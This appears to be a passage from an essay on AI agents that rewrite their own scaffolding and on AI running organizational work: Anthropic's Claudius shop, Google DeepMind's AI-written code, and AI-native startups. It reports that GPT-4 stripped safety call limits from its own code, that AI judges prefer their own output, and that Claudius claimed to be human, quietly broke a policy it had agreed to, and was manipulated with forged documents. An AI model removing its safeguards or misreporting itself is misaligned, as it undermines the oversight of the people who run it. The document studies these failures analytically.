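An agent with a quality of 0.40 and a maximum of 0.90 can gain at most 0.50 in total. It can therefore have no more than 50 rounds that each add 0.01, and its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If every round added at least some fixed amount, quality would eventually pass any fixed maximum. The set of reachable programs would have to expand for that to happen, but expansion alone would not be enough, because each new program could add less than the last.

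An agent that rewrites its scaffolding might be able to check more of its own changes, even if the model stays the same. For example, it could write a tool for testing code in isolation and use it in later rounds to check repairs it previously could not.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If quality has a fixed maximum, gains shrink towards zero | Proved, with a computer-checked proof |
| New scaffolding can expand what a fixed model can reach | Assumed |
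| Each model has a final limit that no scaffolding can exceed | Assumed |
| Gains from repeated revision shrink in practice | Measured, but the cause is unclear |

If both assumptions hold, an agent with a fixed model will eventually level off, but it could have bursts of faster progress first. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that safety checks should track changes to scaffolding as well as to models. That seems sensible, but the proof does little to support it, because the proved part is close to the definition of a maximum and everything interesting about the conclusion comes from the assumptions.

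These measurements cover agents revising their answers, not their own instructions or tools. On 55 software problems, the stronger of two models gained an average of 0.156 in the first round of revision, 0.068 in the second and 0.029 in the third. But problems that were already solved counted as zero gain, so the average would have fallen even if progress on the unsolved ones had not slowed. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, later changes to the code also tended to be smaller than earlier ones. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may be common to editing by both people and machines.

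Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test the first assumption, but did not run it. Researchers would hold the model fixed and add tools one at a time, giving the agent many attempts at each task. This would show whether new tools let the agent solve tasks it never solved before or only solve the same tasks more often. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 percent does not distinguish between these possibilities, because the starting agent might have solved many of the same tasks with enough attempts.

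*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, evolving an agent's scaffolding improved performance little on new tasks and did no better than spending the same money on more attempts. On long games, though, it beat an ordinary search method. Rewriting scaffolding may therefore be most useful where a better way of working helps more than extra attempts.

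### Lessons in files

A fixed model carries information from one task to the next only through its scaffolding. An agent can store a lesson as a note about a past attempt, a rule in its prompt, a written skill or a change to its code. In *Hyperagents*, some agents began recording what they had tried and how each version had scored, without being told to. One agent that designed training goals for a simulated robot built up a list of valid variables and known limits, and its programs stopped failing to compile.

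Some of what they stored was useful for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the improvement procedures that had developed on paper review and robots and applied them to grading answers to difficult mathematics problems. The original procedure made little or no progress in 50 rounds, while the transferred ones produced much better graders. The transferred procedures differed from the original in several ways, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from memory.

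Agents do not always perform better when they store more lessons or skills. Zeng and colleagues tested seven methods, including one that saves lessons from past attempts as memory. Most of the differences between that method and the others were smaller than the ordinary variation between single runs. The researchers also cite studies in which agents accumulated skills without control and some of those skills caused failures.

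An agent that rewrites itself can also lose safeguards or abilities it already had. The seed improver written by Zelikman and colleagues limited how many calls a program could make, but GPT-4 often removed those limits in its revisions as a "simplification". In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, nearly half the child agents could no longer edit code properly. These losses were harmless because the archive still held the parent agents intact. Companies have no such copy to restore when a mill loses a good plant manager, or when aircraft factories undergo the organizational forgetting that researchers suspect.

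A stored lesson can become less useful when the model changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by switching the models used by agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent developed on SWE-bench did even better with a newer model, solving 59.5 percent of tasks compared with 19 percent for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot gained only about one point with either of two other models. These searches lasted days or weeks, so they cannot show whether stored lessons become outdated over years, as a firm's written procedures can.

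### Preferring its own work

Much of an organization's work has no automatic score, so to improve how it does such work, an agent has to judge the results itself. AI models have known biases as judges. They tend to favour longer answers, and their verdict can change with the order of the two answers they are comparing.

Models that act as judges also tend to prefer their own output. An agent that relies on such a judge could therefore keep its own procedure over a better one written by a person. Colombian managers similarly failed to see weaknesses in their own firms.

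AI models do not always judge work by AI favorably. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, the AI reviewers never recommended accepting an agent's paper. But they were looking for faults in a single draft, which may be easier than recognizing that someone else's version is better.

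## Handing an organization's work to AI: Anthropic's shop and Google DeepMind

Many of the barriers in the earlier cases were human. Cutters in Sialkot feared for their pay, plant managers in India left and their routines lapsed, and workers at Analog Devices lost interest in improvements that might cost them their jobs. If AI agents did all the work, these barriers might disappear. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in a January 2025 essay on fully automated firms. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he wrote that people think too much about how smart a single AI will be and overlook what AIs can do collectively because they are digital and "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed."

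### Workers that can be copied

The argument is stronger for the firms in the earlier trials. An Indian mill with one excellent plant manager could not put the same person in its other plants, whereas a firm of AI agents could run copies of its best manager everywhere, along with the team that works well with that manager. In *Bookmark*, Welty quotes Patel's line that such firms "won't be constrained by what's scarce or abundant in human skill distributions". A shortage of directors' time held back many of the mills, but in a firm of AI agents the supply of that time would depend on computing costs.

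Lessons could also spread faster. When one agent finds a better way to handle a late delivery, the firm can update the instructions all its agents share, and every copy will have it the same day. Agents also don't quit or earn piece rates. An owner could run two copies of the firm that differ in one routine and keep the better one, which would be a cleaner experiment than any in Mumbai or Sialkot.

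Xinzhiyuan's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes a scenario in a Google DeepMind report in which 1,000 AIs multiply tenfold every year, reaching 100 million after five years. If they shared what they learned, they might together amount to a superintelligence even if none of them was smarter than a person. The report also discusses obstacles that could slow this down.

But copying spreads mistakes as easily as good habits. The argument also depends on some agent in the firm noticing a possible improvement and being able to tell whether it worked. A small shop in San Francisco provides some evidence on whether agents do this.

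### An agent runs a shop

In 2025 Anthropic let its AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, and they named the shopkeeper Claudius. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent owned a vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs stocked the machine.

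Claudius was fairly good at serving customers. The Decoder reports that it found suppliers for unusual requests such as Dutch specialty foods, set up a service for advance orders and refused to sell illegal products. It was much worse at making money, and the shop ran at a loss. Claudius turned down $100 for a product worth $15, and customers talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. At one point it also claimed to be human.

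Claudius's most relevant failure here was giving discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, the agent agreed and announced an end to the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. In the Indian mills, new practices lapsed over years, often after a manager had left, whereas Claudius abandoned its new policy almost at once, with no change of staff.

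Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had caused many of these problems. An agent trained to please the person it is talking to will tend to grant a discount, even when it has been told to make a profit. The workers in an automated firm can therefore have tendencies that conflict with the owner's interest, even though they aren't paid a piece rate as the cutters were.

### Better tools, checklists and an AI boss

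The second phase went better. Anthropic moved the shop to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and opened machines in New York and London. It gave Claudius software to track customers and suppliers, better web search and a clearer view of its stock. It also added two agents, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a maker of custom merchandise called Clothius. Losing weeks became rare. One day's sales came to $408.75, about twice the target, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*. But at that point the shop had sold only $2,649 toward its $15,000 target for the quarter.

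A checklist was one of the most useful changes. Claudius had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery dates as soon as a customer asked for something. Anthropic made it look up prices and delivery times before answering, so it quoted higher prices and longer waits. The consultants set up the same kind of routine in the weaving mills, and it worked here for a similar reason. Claudius could already check prices but did not reliably do so.

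The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less useful. After Seymour arrived, Claudius gave about 80 percent fewer discounts, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop more than a discount would have. Anthropic also found that Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Someone who counted only discounts would have concluded that Seymour helped the shop, but Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of its chief executive.

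Anthropic did not run a second shop without the changes for comparison, and it introduced many of them at overlapping times, so the improvement could have come mostly from the newer models. People at Anthropic and Andon Labs made the changes after watching the shop and working out what was going wrong, much as the consultants had done in India.

People also caught mistakes that both agents had missed. An employee suggested a contract to buy onions months later at a price fixed in advance, and the agents favored the idea until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. At a machine in the offices of The Wall Street Journal, a reporter got the shop to start giving things away by showing Claudius forged documents in which a board suspended the chief executive's authority and stopped all sales for profit. The Decoder names legal problems and manipulation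 as the main remaining obstacles.

Anthropic's shop was a harder test than most real shops face in that people in the office enjoyed fooling it and even forged board minutes, but an easier one in that Anthropic was an unusually patient landlord and supplier. The experiment also used models from 2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. It is therefore better evidence about what kinds of things go wrong than about how often they would go wrong today.

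### When a second agent helps

Adding a second agent helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Seymour Cash ran on Claude, as Claudius did, which may be why it was so easily persuaded of the same things.

Suppose three agents each get 10 percent of decisions wrong and the firm follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong in 2.8 percent of cases:

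3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Now suppose the three agents are copies of one model. Each is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but in 8 percent of cases a shared blind spot makes all three wrong together. Their other mistakes are independent. The majority is then wrong in about 8.1 percent of cases, so the firm has paid for three agents to get a result hardly better than one agent's. Managers in Nanchang learned from each other partly because they had run different businesses. Copies of one agent can learn much less from each other unless the firm gives them different information or tools.

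Agents also spend effort coordinating. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, holding the tools and computing budget constant so that a team could not score higher just by doing more work. On financial analysis, where agents can study separate parts of a question at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored about 81 percent higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent.

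Using a team of agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks alone. A capable agent leaves fewer errors for other agents to fix, while the messages between them still use up the budget. These were benchmark tasks lasting minutes or hours, with models that are now a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better. Still, the results suggest that whether a firm gets more done by running more copies of an agent depends on whether the work can be divided among them.

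### How much of its work Google DeepMind handed over

Google, a much larger organization, has gone further than the shop in handing work to AI. In October 2024, AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code, and engineers reviewed it. The share rose to 50 percent by the autumn of 2025 and later to 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Agents and developers together finished one complicated migration of old code six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

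Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. If writing code were what held back AI research, the laboratory should have sped up a lot. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. The laboratory's internal index of model capability had been rising at a steady rate, and Google credited the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

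The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes with roughly 75 percent AI involvement rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. But Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) describes the 91 percent as changes that AI completed, which would be a stronger result. Both report that about 88 percent of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

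According to Huxiu, a change counted as autonomous if the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instructions, and only 11.9 percent of changes qualified. The other 88.1 percent therefore include both changes that an engineer largely rewrote and changes that needed three one-line messages. The figure shows how often people were involved but not how much time they spent.

### One slow step

The limit in the earlier example of a ten-step job, where AI sped up only one step, applies to AI research too. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then

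overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The table applies this to an invented research project that takes 100 days, 40 of them spent writing code.

| Step | Before AI | Coding 10 times faster | Same, with twice as much to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Running experiments | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Checking results | 20 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| Deciding what to try next | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
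| Total | 100 days | 64 days | 84 days |

Making the coding ten times faster makes the project only 1.56 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take 60 days. If the agents produce so much that checking takes twice as long, more than half of the saving disappears. Huxiu points to steps in AI development that are hard to speed up, such as training a large model, which takes months, and getting new chips and data centres, which takes years.

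Human attention can be the slow step too, and extra agents do nothing to relieve it. Suppose an engineer spends half an hour steering each change that needs a person, and has six hours a day for it. That is enough for 12 such changes. If 88 percent of changes need steering, the engineer and any number of agents can finish at most 13.6 changes a day:

12 / 0.88 ≈ 13.6

| Changes that need a person | Most changes per engineer per day |
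|---|---|
| 88% | 13.6 |
| 44% | 27 |
| 10% | 120 |
| 1% | 1,200 |

Cutting the share of changes that people have to steer from 88 to 44 percent adds fewer than 14 changes a day, while cutting it from 10 to 1 percent adds more than a thousand. A laboratory could therefore automate for a long time with modest results and then speed up suddenly, until it reached the next slow step. This makes the steady rise in Google's index up to October weak evidence about what will happen when people have to steer only a few percent of changes.

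Scientists outside AI laboratories already see the slowest step in their work shifting. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They mostly spent the time on more research, and they reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to check what AI produced. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI has helped less with laboratory work. The time savings are self-reported, and many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells such tools. But a company promoting AI would have little reason to invent the backlog.

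Like agents that rewrite their own instructions, a laboratory with such a backlog may already have a good proposal but no easy way to identify it.

### A different account in November

On November 29, at most seven weeks after the safety report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict it in an interview with the Financial Times. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems helped researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with the faster launch schedule, in which Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18. He did not claim that the process ran without people, and said Google would keep human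 oversight.

Both accounts could be true. AI progress may get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Suppose Google's index had been rising by 10 points a year and would have slowed to 8 without help from AI. If AI added the missing 2 points, the index would keep rising by 10, and the safety report's finding of no acceleration would be correct. Kavukcuoglu could also correctly call AI a major factor, since a fifth of the progress depended on it. Google has no control group to show how fast the laboratory would have moved without AI, so it can't tell how much AI contributed.

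The laboratory may also have sped up in the weeks between. Most of the four models came out after the safety report's data ended in September. But four releases in five weeks are poor evidence of a speedup, because a company can release several sizes of one model without progressing faster. Google was also planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year, so extra computing power could explain much of the improvement.

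The two statements also had different audiences. A company uses a safety report to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that would call for stricter precautions, so it has some reason to find that the model has not. A chief executive talking to a financial newspaper has a reason to make the company sound as if it is pulling ahead. The safety report deserves more weight on the pace of progress up to September because it is based on measurements, and the published accounts of the interview include none from Kavukcuoglu.

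Experts disagreed about the same question before either statement, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop. Some observers see the growing use of AI in laboratories as a sign that fully automated research is coming, with rapid progress that people may struggle to understand or control. Others see it as another software tool for researchers. Google's figures so far fit either view, since a laboratory moving toward full automation would also go through a stage in which people steer most of the changes.

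### Who still works at AI-native firms

Young companies built around AI show how firms staff themselves when they can choose their structure from the start. In *AI-Native Firms*, Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also ran the startup trial, compared such companies with other American startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms were 25 percent smaller, with a larger share of engineers and smaller shares of managers and beginners. The table applies the average differences to a hypothetical startup of 100 people.

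| | Ordinary startup | AI-native startup |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 100 | 75 |
| Engineers (share 13% higher) | 40 | 34 |
| Managers (share 15% lower) | 15 | 10 |
| Entry-level staff (share 15% lower) | 20 | 13 |

The AI-native firm in the example also has fewer engineers, though they make up a larger share of its staff. Its hierarchy is flatter by about half a level of seniority. So AI-native firms have removed some of the layers in which foremen and plant managers used to resist changes, but they still have two thirds as many managers as an ordinary startup.

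Investors valued the two kinds of firm about equally, so the AI-native firms were worth roughly a third more per employee. Kim and Koning infer from this that each employee creates more value. They may be right, but valuations reflect what investors expect in the future, and investors in these years were enthusiastic about anything involving AI. The founders who chose to build around AI may also have differed from the others in ways that affect both hiring and valuation.

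Much of the difference seems to come from what the firms sell. Kim and Koning found that startups did without large teams of knowledge workers mainly by building AI into the product, so that software does for customers what a firm's staff might otherwise do. Adding AI tools to existing work mattered less. Building AI into the product is harder for an established company, which would have to replace its product as well as its routines. People still decide what the product should do, and because these firms hire fewer beginners, they could eventually run short of people experienced enough to make those decisions.
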